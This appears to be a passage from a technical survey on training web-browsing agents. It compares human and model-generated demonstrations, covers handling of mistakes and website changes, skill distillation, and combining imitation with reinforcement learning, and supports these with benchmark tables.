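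Other methods avoid live trials. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) trains only on recordings and assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading cue. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system trained with past positions hidden in half of its examples, which forced the model to use other cues.

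These experiments involve games, simulated robots and driving. A misleading cue may also be why the cloned agents pressed "Submit" too early on MiniWoB++, but their developers did not test this.

### Mistakes and how people fix them

Many projects would discard a session in which someone booking a flight picks June 12 instead of June 21, notices the wrong date on the results page and reopens the calendar. Wang and colleagues write that earlier projects asked annotators for sessions in which every step was correct, and that this limits a model's ability to notice and fix errors.

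Annotators can leave their mistakes in the recordings. For example, an annotator might pick the wrong date, then reopen the calendar to correct it. If the reflector marks the first step as wrong, the agent does not train on that step, so it doesn't learn to pick the wrong date. It does train on reopening the calendar, along with written reasoning about what went wrong.

Agents and people make different mistakes. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,500 attempts by 12 agents with several training datasets, including OpenCUA's recordings. Errors in the training data were mostly slips that show immediately, such as a click in the wrong place. Agents more often planned badly or misjudged their progress. The consequences of these errors could take several steps to appear, and agents found them much harder to recover from.

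The same team built a test that replays an agent's mistake, sometimes with the steps that followed it, and then has another agent take over. The 32-billion-parameter version of OpenCUA completed 45.5% of tasks at the easiest setting and 25.9% when it started five steps after the mistake. It recognized the error right away in only about half of the cases.

Bu and colleagues then trained a smaller model on different mixtures of data, always with 100,000 steps in total.

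| Training data | Recovery test | OSWorld | OSWorld, success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps without corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| 90% human steps, 10% corrections of human mistakes | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| 90% human steps, 10% corrections of agents' mistakes | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |

Corrections of agents' mistakes helped far more. To produce them, the team ran agents on 20,000 tasks, reset the computer to a point where an attempt had gone wrong, and had an agent continue with advice drawn from other attempts. The human and agent corrections came from different systems, so the type of mistake may not explain the whole difference. Like Pix2Act's tree search, the method needs an environment that researchers can reset.

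Too many corrections can make an agent worse. With data generated entirely by agents, success on OSWorld was 21.4% when corrections made up 10% of the steps. When they made up 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections.

### Websites that change

A recording also captures a website at one moment. If Harbour Books moves its "Opening hours" link into a menu, the recorded click no longer works.

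Ishmam and Marino measured this with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions. The content and tasks stay the same, but the layout, code and some features change. For example, some old versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern version of the shop shows pop-up ads. The table gives success rates for the Qwen-3 model trained on different data.

| Trained on | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
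|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted only) | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 barely helped on version 1, and it cut success on version 5 by about half compared with no training. Training on five versions helped on every version tested, including version 6, which was not in the training data. The five-version training set also had about five times as many demonstrations, so variety may not be the only reason for the improvement.

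Having people record every task again after each redesign would be expensive. Ishmam and Marino had people correct a written plan for each task once, using a single version of the site. A stronger model then followed the plans on all six versions and completed 757 of the 768 training tasks. The resulting data therefore records the model's clicks rather than a person's.

### BrowserBC: written skills instead of clicks

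*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces BrowserBC, which also keeps the procedure and discards the clicks. It turns recordings into written instructions, or skills, that an agent reads while it works. The agent's weights don't change, so this is not behavior cloning in the usual sense, despite the title.

They argue that current agents can click and type well enough, but waste effort because they see only one page at a time. An agent doesn't know where a site keeps things, which route is shortest, or what shows that a task is finished. People who use the site often do know, and their routes reveal some of it. BrowserBC extracts this knowledge in four stages:

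1. It cleans each recording by removing misclicks, waiting time, screen coordinates and private details, and divides the rest into meaningful parts, such as filling in a form.
2. A language model writes a skill card. The card covers when the skill applies, the steps, signs of progress, proof of completion, common failures and ways to recover.
3. The system merges similar cards and links general skills to special cases, such as a payment form.
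4. During a task, it finds the few cards that best match and adds them to the agent's prompt. If a card conflicts with the live page, the agent should trust the page.

A card for the bookshop might tell the agent to open the shop's own site, look for a holiday notice, and stop only when it finds the hours for the right date. These instructions would still make sense if the site were redesigned.

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the skills and carried out the tasks. WebArena-Hard contains 258 WebArena tasks, and ClawBench uses live websites.

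| Test | Tasks | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Hard, all tasks | 258 | 60.5% | 81.4% |
| WebArena-Hard, tasks across several sites | 48 | 43.8% | 75.0% |
| WebArena-Hard, forum tasks | 42 | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| ClawBench | 152 | 32.9% | 68.4% |

On WebArena-Hard, the median number of tool calls also fell from 24 to 16. An agent that had to follow the skills even when the page contradicted them scored 77.5%, so some freedom to depart from them helped.

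The quality of the skills depended heavily on which model wrote them. On 30 tasks, skills written by Sonnet raised success by at least 20 percentage points for both Sonnet and a smaller agent, while skills written by Qwen-3.7-plus helped little. With Sonnet's skills, the smaller agent completed 77% of the tasks and Sonnet completed 80%, a difference of one task. In a separate study of 30 desktop tasks, the agent solved 11 without skills and 6 more with them. Many of the 13 remaining failures involved problems that a correct procedure doesn't solve, such as pop-up dialogs and file pickers.

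These are large gains, but the tests favored BrowserBC. For WebArena-Hard, the skills came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks, so the agent received advice based on a closely related solution. The result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on unfamiliar kinds of task.

The ClawBench result is harder still to interpret. The agent first attempted the tasks without skills, and the system then wrote skills from the successful attempts. The model writing them could also use the benchmark's grading criteria and verified human demonstrations. On later runs, the agent received one matching skill for each task. Jiang and colleagues removed answers and private details from the skills, but a skill could still reveal what the grader would look for. The 35.5-point gain therefore reflects earlier attempts and knowledge of the grading criteria as well as human browsing knowledge.

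The experiments also don't test the claim that skills are a better way to use recordings than training on clicks. They compare an agent with skills to the same agent without them, and include no model trained on the recorded actions. The results don't separately report the tests of transfer between sites and of altered pages that were promised in the introduction. ClawBench's live sites change between runs, which is some evidence that the skills can tolerate small changes. The websites in *TimeWarp* would allow a stricter test, in which one agent trains on clicks from version 1, another reads skills written from the same sessions, and both attempt the tasks on version 5.

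The results support a narrower use. A company whose staff repeat the same tasks on the same sites could record those tasks once and give a capable agent written instructions based on the recordings, without training a model. Those instructions would still depend on what the staff did on screen. If the person checking Harbour Books already knew about the holiday closure, the recording would not show a search for a notice, and the model writing the instructions would have to add that step without an example.

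## Are demonstrations made by models better than those made by people?

Demonstrations made by strong models have so far worked better than human ones for training small agents on everyday web tasks. In the most direct comparison, Gupta and colleagues had people and a model carry out the same tasks. An agent trained on the model's sessions completed 53.0% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 35.4% for one trained on the human sessions. But the two sets of recordings also differed in other ways, and people can still demonstrate tasks that automated pipelines can't reach.

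### How models make demonstrations

In most pipelines, a language model proposes tasks, a strong model (the teacher) attempts them in a browser, a judge rejects the failures, and a smaller model (the student) trains on the rest. The last step is behavior cloning with a model as the demonstrator, a form of distillation (training a student on a teacher's output).

In *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) started from a million prominent websites. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, rejected 85% of them as unsafe or unsuitable and wrote a task for each of the remaining 150,000. The same model then attempted the tasks and judged the results, rating 16.7% of the attempts successful with full confidence. The team kept these, except for very short attempts and any that met a server error, a CAPTCHA or another block, which left 7,463 demonstrations,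 about one for every 20 tasks.

Models were better than people at proposing feasible tasks. Workers could complete 54% of the tasks that people wrote when given only a website's address and some criteria, compared with 75% to 89% of the tasks written by three language models. People did about as well as the models on popular sites but much worse on obscure ones.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BrowserForge*, made 203,238 attempts, each on a different website. About 30% of the steps passed filtering, and the team trained on 200,000 of those steps, equivalent to about 20,000 attempts. They also measured how much each part of the cleaning helped a student model with 4 billion parameters.

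| Training data | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| All attempts, unfiltered | 24.0% |
| Attempts that ended properly | 27.0% |
| Attempts that the judge accepted | 29.0% |
| Attempts that passed both filters | 31.0% |
| The same, with the reasoning rewritten in one format | 33.3% |

Training on unfiltered attempts did not help, so the judge that filters them is essential, but it makes mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with human labels. WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45% of the attempts that people had labelled as failures, and WebJudge passed at least 22%. The paper's own judge, which checks each requirement against the screenshots most relevant to it, passed between 1% and 8%.

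The effect on the training data depends on how often the teacher succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and the judge passes every success and a share f of the failures. The share of failures among the accepted attempts is then

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

| Teacher's real success rate | f = 45% | f = 22% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 31% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 49% |

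Even a lenient judge accepts mostly good demonstrations when the tasks are easy, but if the teacher can rarely do the tasks, most of the accepted attempts may be failures.

Some pipelines avoid parts of this process. For 16,000 of their trajectories, Gupta and colleagues had a simple program follow a planned route of links, then had a language model write an instruction to fit the route. The program can check that it reached each address, so no judge is needed. *WebWorld* (2026) describes generating 8,000 trajectories inside a model's simulation of the web. *SynthAgent* (2025) warns that such simulations can introduce invented details, and that pipelines based on online tutorials can copy outdated instructions. Its method corrects tasks that don't match what the agent finds on the site and removes aimless steps from the trajectories.

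### MolmoWeb's comparison

Gemini 3 Flash produced most of MolmoWeb's synthetic trajectories. It read each page's accessibility tree and chose elements by number. A program took a screenshot at every step and converted the element numbers into screen positions, so a student model that sees only screenshots could learn from the session. WebVoyager's judge decided which attempts to keep. The human demonstrators worked through a checklist of subtasks in an ordinary browser, and a reviewer checked each session.

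For the most controlled test, the team collected 2,700 trajectories from each source, using the same instructions. DeepShop is a benchmark of shopping tasks.

| Source of the 2,700 trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.4% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| Model | 53.0% | 16.8% | 24.4% |

A larger experiment used nearly all the data available at the time, with different numbers of trajectories from each source.

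| Training data | Trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 28,000 | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| Synthetic only | 106,000 | 67.8% | 22.0% |
| Both | 134,000 | 68.5% | 21.4% |

Adding the human sessions changed the scores by less than a percentage point, up on one benchmark and down on the other. The amount of synthetic data can't explain the whole gap, because a model trained on 1% of the mixed data scored 44.5% on WebVoyager, well above the 27.8% scored by the model trained only on 28,000 human sessions. On Online-Mind2Web, however, the model trained on 1% of the mixed data scored 11.7%, slightly below the human-only model.

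On WebVoyager, training on 28,000 human sessions gave a lower score than training on 2,700 did in the smaller experiment. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, so the choice of tasks may matter as much as the number of sessions.

### Why did the human sessions teach less?

Gupta and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of which they tested separately:

- People explored and took detours, especially on unfamiliar sites. Human sessions averaged 20.8 steps, compared with 11.4 for the main synthetic set.
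- People scrolled by varying amounts, while the model always scrolled by one full screen.
- Some actions, such as dragging or scrolling inside a panel, appeared only in the human data and were hard to learn.
- The teacher wrote its reasoning as it acted. For the human sessions, a model added the reasoning afterwards.
- The accessibility tree told the teacher things about the page that weren't obvious from its appearance, which probably led to more direct routes.

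The longer human sessions should have helped by giving the model more steps to learn from. At those average lengths, 2,700 human sessions contain about 56,000 steps, and 2,700 synthetic ones about 31,000. But length may also have hurt the human-trained model during testing, because the larger experiment stopped each attempt after 30 steps. That leaves little room for an agent that has learned to take as many steps as people do. A test with a higher limit would show how much of the gap comes from running out of steps.

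Filtering with WebVoyager's own judge may have introduced bias, but that can't be the main explanation, because the synthetic data also nearly doubled the score on Online-Mind2Web, which has a different judge.

Overlap between training and test websites is a more serious problem for the larger experiment. Gupta and colleagues wrote some of the synthetic tasks by hand, mainly for the sites in WebVoyager, and had models write others to resemble benchmark tasks. The human set also included benchmark-like tasks, but its handwritten tasks covered a broader range of everyday uses. Some of the 40-point gap on WebVoyager therefore probably comes from training on the sites used in the test. This problem doesn't affect the smaller experiment, where both groups followed the same instructions.

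The smaller experiment is good evidence that the synthetic sessions were easier to learn from, but not that Gemini browses better than people do. A fairer test of the browsing itself would use reasoning written by the same model for both sets of sessions, standardize the scrolling, and remove the detours from the human sessions.

### Does variety matter more than the source?

A pipeline can visit far more websites than a team of annotators. Tang and colleagues excluded sites that appear in the benchmarks, so their student model's improvement from 25.66% to 33.33% on Online-Mind2Web did not come from training on the test sites. A larger student, with 9 billion parameters, improved from 29.33% to 38.00%.

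Tang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on existing open-source data, using the same amount as they had from BrowserForge. It then matched 32.7% of recorded steps on a version of Mind2Web with screenshots, compared with 41.3% after training on BrowserForge and 38.2% with no additional training. They credit both the variety of websites in BrowserForge and the cleaning of its data. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

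More varied data did not eliminate the looping described earlier. In 71 of the 100 attempts the team examined, the smaller student kept clicking the same spot, going back or scrolling without making progress.

Trabucco and colleagues added synthetic data to human demonstrations from Mind2Web. With only 32 recorded human actions, the synthetic data raised step accuracy by 89.5% in relative terms, and with 256 it raised accuracy by 12.1%. With the full human training set, it made little difference on Mind2Web's own tests but raised accuracy by 156% on 500 demonstrations from other websites.

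That last figure is probably inflated, because the 500 test demonstrations came from the same pipeline as the synthetic training data. A model that had learned the pipeline's patterns would match more of its recorded steps, much as models trained on WebLINX scored higher by copying its annotators' phrasing. In MolmoWeb, the roles were nearly reversed, and human data added little to a large synthetic set. In both projects, a second source of demonstrations helped little when the first was already large and resembled the test.

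### Does the teacher set a ceiling?

Student models usually perform worse than their teachers. The table compares MolmoWeb with its Gemini teacher. It also includes agents from *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which were trained on sessions by GPT-5.4.

| Student | Benchmark | Student's score | Teacher's score | Student as share of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb, 8 billion parameters | WebVoyager | 78.2% | 85.6% | 91% |
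| MolmoWeb, 8 billion | Online-Mind2Web | 35.3% | 44.8% | 79% |
| MolmoWeb, 8 billion | DeepShop | 42.3% | 55.3% | 76% |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion | WebVoyager | 86.6% | 93.4% | 93% |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion | Online-Mind2Web | 63.4% | 83.4% | 76% |
| Fara-1.5, 27 billion | Online-Mind2Web | 72.3% | 83.4% | 87% |

On Online-Mind2Web, the two students of similar size each reached about the same share of their own teacher's score, although one teacher scored almost twice as high as the other. This suggests that a better teacher raises the student's score, but the students also started from different models and trained on different data.

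Gupta and colleagues point out that MolmoWeb is presumably much smaller than Gemini and that its task is harder because it works only from screenshots. Larger versions of Fara-1.5 did better with the same training data, with success on Online-Mind2Web rising from 57.3% at 4 billion parameters to 72.3% at 27 billion.

Awadallah and colleagues describe the teacher's score as an approximate upper bound for this kind of training. They also restrict the teacher so that the student can imitate it. For example, GPT-5.4 may not skip steps by writing complicated web addresses, because these are hard for small models to reproduce. An attempt enters the training data only if it passes checks that the result is correct, the route is efficient, and the agent consulted the user where it should have.

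A student model can outperform its teacher, because filtering can make the training data better than the teacher's usual performance. Suppose a teacher takes a good route 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If the judge removes every bad attempt, the student trains only on the good route. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) trained a student on 312 human demonstrations combined with alternative actions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested along the way. The student outperformed Claude, its teacher, on desktop tasks, and the mixture worked better than the human demonstrations alone or direct distillation from Claude.

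### Learning from a teacher that reveals only text

A common way to distill a language model is to train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. These probabilities aren't available for the strongest closed models, so a student can learn only from the text they generate. Ishmam and Marino found that the teacher's writing style then becomes an obstacle.

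They measure how surprising a text is to the cloned student by the average behavior cloning loss per token. They subtract the surprise of the student's own response from that of the teacher's correction. If the student typically gives its own tokens a probability of 0.8 and the teacher's tokens 0.3, the difference is 1.20 − 0.22 = 0.98.

Most of the extra surprisal was in the teacher's reasoning rather than its choice of action, so ordinary training mostly teaches the student to copy the teacher's wording. GPT-5.5 therefore had to write its corrections in the student's style.

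Ishmam and Marino also give more weight to the sentences that matter for the decision. For each sentence s in the reasoning, they calculate

Δₛ = log P(a* | all the reasoning) − log P(a* | the reasoning without s)

where a* is the corrected action and P is the student's probability. If removing a sentence lowers the action's probability from 0.6 to 0.3, Δₛ is 0.69. Sentences with a higher Δₛ get more weight than others in the same step. A KL penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to its earlier style but leaves it free to adopt the new action. Together, the weighting and the penalty raised success from 36.3% to the 41.1% reported earlier.

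The choice of teacher made a larger difference. The student reached a 33.3% success rate when Claude Opus 5 wrote the corrections and 26.9% when the smaller Qwen-3.8 did. The student had first learned to imitate GPT-5.5's sessions, which may have given GPT-5.5's corrections an advantage. When the student corrected its own mistakes, its success rate was 24.3%, lower than before the corrections.

Even the best version reached only 58% of GPT-5.5's success rate on the same websites. On Online-Mind2Web's live sites, every student model in the study scored below 8%. MolmoWeb's 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on far more websites, scored 31.3% there, so better corrections on a few sites probably can't replace training on many.

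### What can people still demonstrate?

Fan and colleagues argue that automated collection fails when a site detects bots, shows a CAPTCHA or requires a personal login, such as one for a bank account. The rules of the pipelines support this. Trabucco and colleagues discard blocked attempts; Tang and colleagues exclude tasks that involve registering, logging in or paying; and Awadallah and colleagues forbid their teacher to create accounts or complete purchases on live sites.

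MolmoWeb's comparison did not test this human advantage. When Gupta and colleagues had language models write tasks for the human demonstrators, they told the models to avoid logins and personal information. The demonstrators therefore spent much of their time on tasks that a model could also do.

Awadallah and colleagues work around the restrictions by building replicas of six kinds of application, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. An agent can send a message or make a booking there without affecting anyone, and a program can compare the database before and after to identify what changed. The team's older model, trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of new tasks in these replicas. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5, which had trained in them, completed 71.8%, and its teacher completed 79.4%.

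In a separate test, they built replicas of four public websites, including GitHub and Allrecipes. Adding training on the replicas raised success on the real sites from 73.4% to 83.4%. Training on a replica can therefore improve performance on the original site, though the test did not cover real accounts or payments.

The replicas also depend on human demonstrations. The team recorded people using the real application, and a coding agent built a copy from those recordings. People then reviewed the copy, typically over three to five rounds. A model could use this copy as a practice environment and generate many more demonstrations than the few that people had recorded.

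People may not keep their advantage over models on bot checks for long. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a program that generates practice CAPTCHAs of 70 types, each with a known solution.

A more lasting reason to record people is that no model can yet do some tasks. A pipeline gets no correct demonstrations of a task its teacher always fails, and if the judge is lenient, most of the "successes" the pipeline keeps for very hard tasks will be false. But there are fewer such tasks as teachers improve. Awadallah and colleagues' previous teacher completed 67% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, compared with 83% for GPT-5.4.

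Models have a less clear cost advantage over people than one might expect. Awadallah and colleagues put the cost of their earlier pipeline at about $1 per task. Fan and colleagues' human sessions averaged 1.07 minutes, so the browsing time would cost about 36 cents at $20 an hour. Much of the expense of human data must therefore come from recruiting and training people, checking their work and repeating failed recordings.

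Synthetic demonstrations may also derive partly from human browsing. Gemini and GPT models learned from human writing, and their makers may have trained them on recorded human browsing sessions as well. Gupta and colleagues note that the developers of the most capable web agents disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a teacher model's skill came from human demonstrations. If much of it did, MolmoWeb's experiment compared learning directly from people with learning through a larger model that had already learned from many people.

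## What does reinforcement learning add to imitation?

Reinforcement learning can make an agent better than the model or people it first imitated, which imitation alone seldom does. In one recent case, a small agent imitated 412 sessions by a much larger model, then practiced on live websites and reached a higher success rate than that model. But an agent learns very little from practice unless it sometimes succeeds, so most developers begin with a short imitation stage and then train the agent on its own attempts.

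### Why practice needs some early success

Suppose booking a table takes six correct steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 at the end if the booking is right and 0 otherwise. An agent that gets each step right 20% of the time succeeds about once in 15,600 attempts (0.2⁶). If imitation raises its accuracy to 70% per step, it succeeds about once in 8.5 attempts.

Many current systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which shows why this matters. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage

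A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where R is the attempt's own reward. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group's average replaces the second network that predicted scores in WebGPT's training.

If one of five attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If all five fail or all five succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model's weights don't change.

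*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has 48 groups with mixed results. The table shows how many attempts that would take if every task had the same success rate.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that five attempts give mixed results | Attempts needed for 48 mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0064% (the first agent above) | 0.03% | about 750,000 |
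| 1% | 5% | about 4,900 |
| 11.8% (the second agent above) | 47% | about 520 |
| 50% | 94% | about 260 |
| 95% | 23% | about 1,060 |

GRPO also gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful booking gets as much credit as the click that made the booking. It takes many attempts to separate the useful steps from the useless ones. A demonstrated session is much more informative because it gives the model a target at every step.

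Reinforcement learning can work without an imitation stage, depending on the model. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to untrained models in WebShop, the simulated store. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) rose from 0% to 0.8%, while Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) rose from 0.8% to 64.8%. With an imitation stage first, they reached 80.5% and 84.4%, respectively.

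### When should a developer switch?

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a computing budget between imitation and reinforcement learning. A 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3, rather than people, produced the demonstrations for an 8-billion-parameter student. The researchers ran 1,370 training configurations that varied ten settings, such as the learning rate and the randomness of the agent's choices. Repeating every configuration would have taken too much computation, so they repeatedly resampled the finished runs and counted how often each value of a setting performed best.

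They then started reinforcement learning from several points along one imitation run. Switching early, but not immediately, worked best. On MiniWoB++ tasks absent from training, imitation alone reached its highest success rate after about 11 exaFLOPs (11 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The combined method reached the same rate after about 6 exaFLOPs, or 45% less compute. These totals include the compute used for the teacher's failed attempts, but not for the search through 1,370 configurations. A team with a different model might have to repeat part of that search.

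The table gives final success rates, including results on WorkArena, a set of 33 office tasks in business software.

| Agent | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, practiced tasks with new details | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, prompted only | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation only | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
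| Teacher | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

On WorkArena, reinforcement learning alone achieved nothing on the tasks the agent practiced, as one would expect if the agent rarely earned a reward. After imitation, it added 7 points on those tasks but only 2.4 on new ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The trained agents never solved 14 of the 33 tasks. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute these failures to the teacher's limits and the scarcity of rewards.

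The best settings for reinforcement learning also depended on how much imitation training came first. Selecting practice tasks by difficulty helped an agent with no imitation training but hurt one that had it. Showing the agent error messages had the same effects, probably because imitation had already removed the most common errors.

### OpenWebRL: 412 demonstrations, then live websites

MiniWoB++ and WorkArena are controlled environments, but Yang and colleagues trained their agent on the open web. They started from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads screenshots. The expert was again a model, this time the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The team kept 412 of the expert's successful sessions, covering 70 websites, and chose the shortest success for each task.

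The agent then practiced on about 2,200 other tasks, while GPT-4.1 judged whether each completed attempt succeeded. Attempts could last up to 15 steps at first and up to 30 later. The main training run collected about 54,000 attempts and used about 300 hours of computing time on Nvidia B200 chips.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
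| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Teacher | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

The student outscored its teacher on all three benchmarks, whereas MolmoWeb and Fara-1.5, which learned by imitation, scored below theirs. The tests used o4-mini and GPT-4o as judges instead of the model that judged the agent during training, so the agent had not simply learned to produce results that its training judge would accept. However, all three judges are OpenAI models and may make some of the same mistakes. The Online-Mind2Web scores also come from a judging procedure other than WebJudge, so they are hard to compare with most of the scores reported earlier for that benchmark.

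Comparing the 412 demonstrations with the hundreds of thousands used for MolmoWeb would be misleading without counting the 54,000 practice attempts, because reinforcement learning still needs a great deal of browsing. It removes the need for a demonstrator who can already do the task, but it needs a judge instead.

The imitation stage mattered most for difficult tasks. On the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning added 22.3 points when it followed imitation and 2.3 points when it started from the untrained model. Reinforcement learning also shortened the agent's average attempt from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The agent wrote more when it was reviewing what it had tried or working out what was blocking it.

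Some of this success depended on what the agent could observe. After each action, the browser reported the result in a short message, such as that a scroll had not moved the page. These messages address the looping common among agents trained by imitation. In versions limited to 15 steps of practice, removing the messages lowered success on Online-Mind2Web from 65.0% to 57.0%. Hiding the agent's earlier reasoning lowered it to 41.3%.

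### Can there be too much imitation?

Yang and colleagues also tried starting from 1,900 demonstrations instead of 412. That agent was fairly strong at first, but it soon stopped improving and finished below the one that started from 412. They suspect that heavy imitation leaves a model less able to change. The larger set was also less carefully selected, so quantity may not be the only cause.

One possible mechanism is that imitation leaves too little variation for GRPO, which trains an agent by comparing attempts at the same task. Vattikonda and colleagues found that imitation greatly reduces the randomness in a model's choices. If five attempts are nearly identical, they will usually all succeed or all fail, and the agent learns nothing from them. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

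A simpler way to use practice is to clone only the agent's successful attempts. When Yang and colleagues did this repeatedly, success on Online-Mind2Web fell below 30%, while GRPO raised it above 50% (both figures exclude tasks that a website blocked). GRPO also uses the failed attempts, which cloning discards, to make bad actions less likely. But the cloning version also lacked the filter for groups with identical results, so the two methods differed in more than their use of failures.

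Training an agent to imitate its own successful attempts sometimes works. Vattikonda and colleagues used this method for their Qwen 2.5 student because it was more stable than GRPO. It raised the student's success rate from 57.0% after imitation to 65.0% on MiniWoB++ tasks that the student had practiced, but with new details.

### Learning from consequences without a reward

Rewards are hard to obtain on most websites. For example, a site may confirm that it received a form without showing whether every field was right. Zhang and colleagues propose early experience, a method between imitation and reinforcement learning in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions without rewards.

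The team starts from the pages in an expert's demonstrations. On each page, the agent proposes actions that differ from the expert's, and the system carries them out and records the results. For instance, where the expert entered a valid date, the agent might enter an invalid one and get an error message. The team uses these results in two ways.

In *implicit world modeling*, the model learns to predict the result of an action before it trains on the demonstrations as usual. The loss has the same form as the behavior cloning loss, with the next page as the target:

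L = −Σ log p(next page | current page, action)

In *self-reflection*, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. If the budget is $20, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt costs too much while a $15 blue one meets every requirement. The model then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

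The WebShop experiment used 1,571 human sessions, so here the experts were people. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| First stage | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation with implicit world modeling | 58.6% | 91.4% |
| Imitation with self-reflection | 58.2% | 89.8% |

Early experience with about 200 human sessions, an eighth of the total, did better than imitating the full set. Reinforcement learning then added more than 30 points to every version, whereas in the original WebShop study of 2022 it had left the success rate almost unchanged. All three final scores are well above the 59.6% that human experts achieved in that study, although the test requests may have been different.

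Seeing the consequences of actions seems essential. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, success fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. OpenCUA's added reasoning helped, but a much stronger model wrote it after comparing the screen before and after each action.

The results on more realistic websites are much weaker. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks, both methods raised the same Llama model's success rate from 4.9% to 8.5%, or from about 8 tasks to 14. The demonstrations there came from other agents.

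Early experience doesn't need rewards, but to try several actions on the same page, the system must be able to return to that page each time, which many live sites don't allow. The model also learns which action to take only on pages the expert reached. Its training data includes the pages that mistakes lead to but, unlike DAgger's, no examples of what to do there.

### Agents that search for answers

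Rewards are easier to arrange for question answering, because a developer can begin with a known answer and write a question that leads to it. *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a model explore the web around a Wikipedia topic and write a question about what it found. The model then made the question harder by removing clues, for example replacing "Manchester United" with a vague description of a leading football club. These changes lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 86.6% to 67.1%.

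Their 8-billion-parameter agent first imitated a commercial model's correct attempts, using about 13,000 training samples. It then practiced on about 12,000 questions while another model checked its answers against the known ones. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 7.9% to 15.7% on BrowseComp, a set of very difficult search questions, and from 43.7% to 50.0% on GAIA, a broader test of AI assistants. The average number of searches and page visits rose from about 11 to over 16, whereas it fell in OpenWebRL. Persistence helped on these questions, and the team gradually raised the limit from 50 actions to 100.

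In *WebDancer*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained agents by imitation before reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ-Plus as the experts. Agents trained without the imitation stage scored only 5% on GAIA, even with three attempts at each question. The best agent trained with both stages scored 64.1%.

Their results also suggest that reinforcement learning often makes an agent more consistent instead of teaching it something new. For models not already trained to reason at length, one attempt after reinforcement learning succeeded about as often as the best of three attempts before it. For QwQ-32B, which had such training, the improvement was marginal. OpenWebRL's agent probably also learned to complete some tasks that its imitation-only version could not, since it did better even when both had four attempts per task.

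### What is known about commercial agents?

Like Gupta and colleagues, Liu and colleagues point to a lack of disclosure. They write that stronger commercial models "remain opaque in their training details", citing OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Wu and colleagues attribute the abilities of OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, to end-to-end reinforcement learning.

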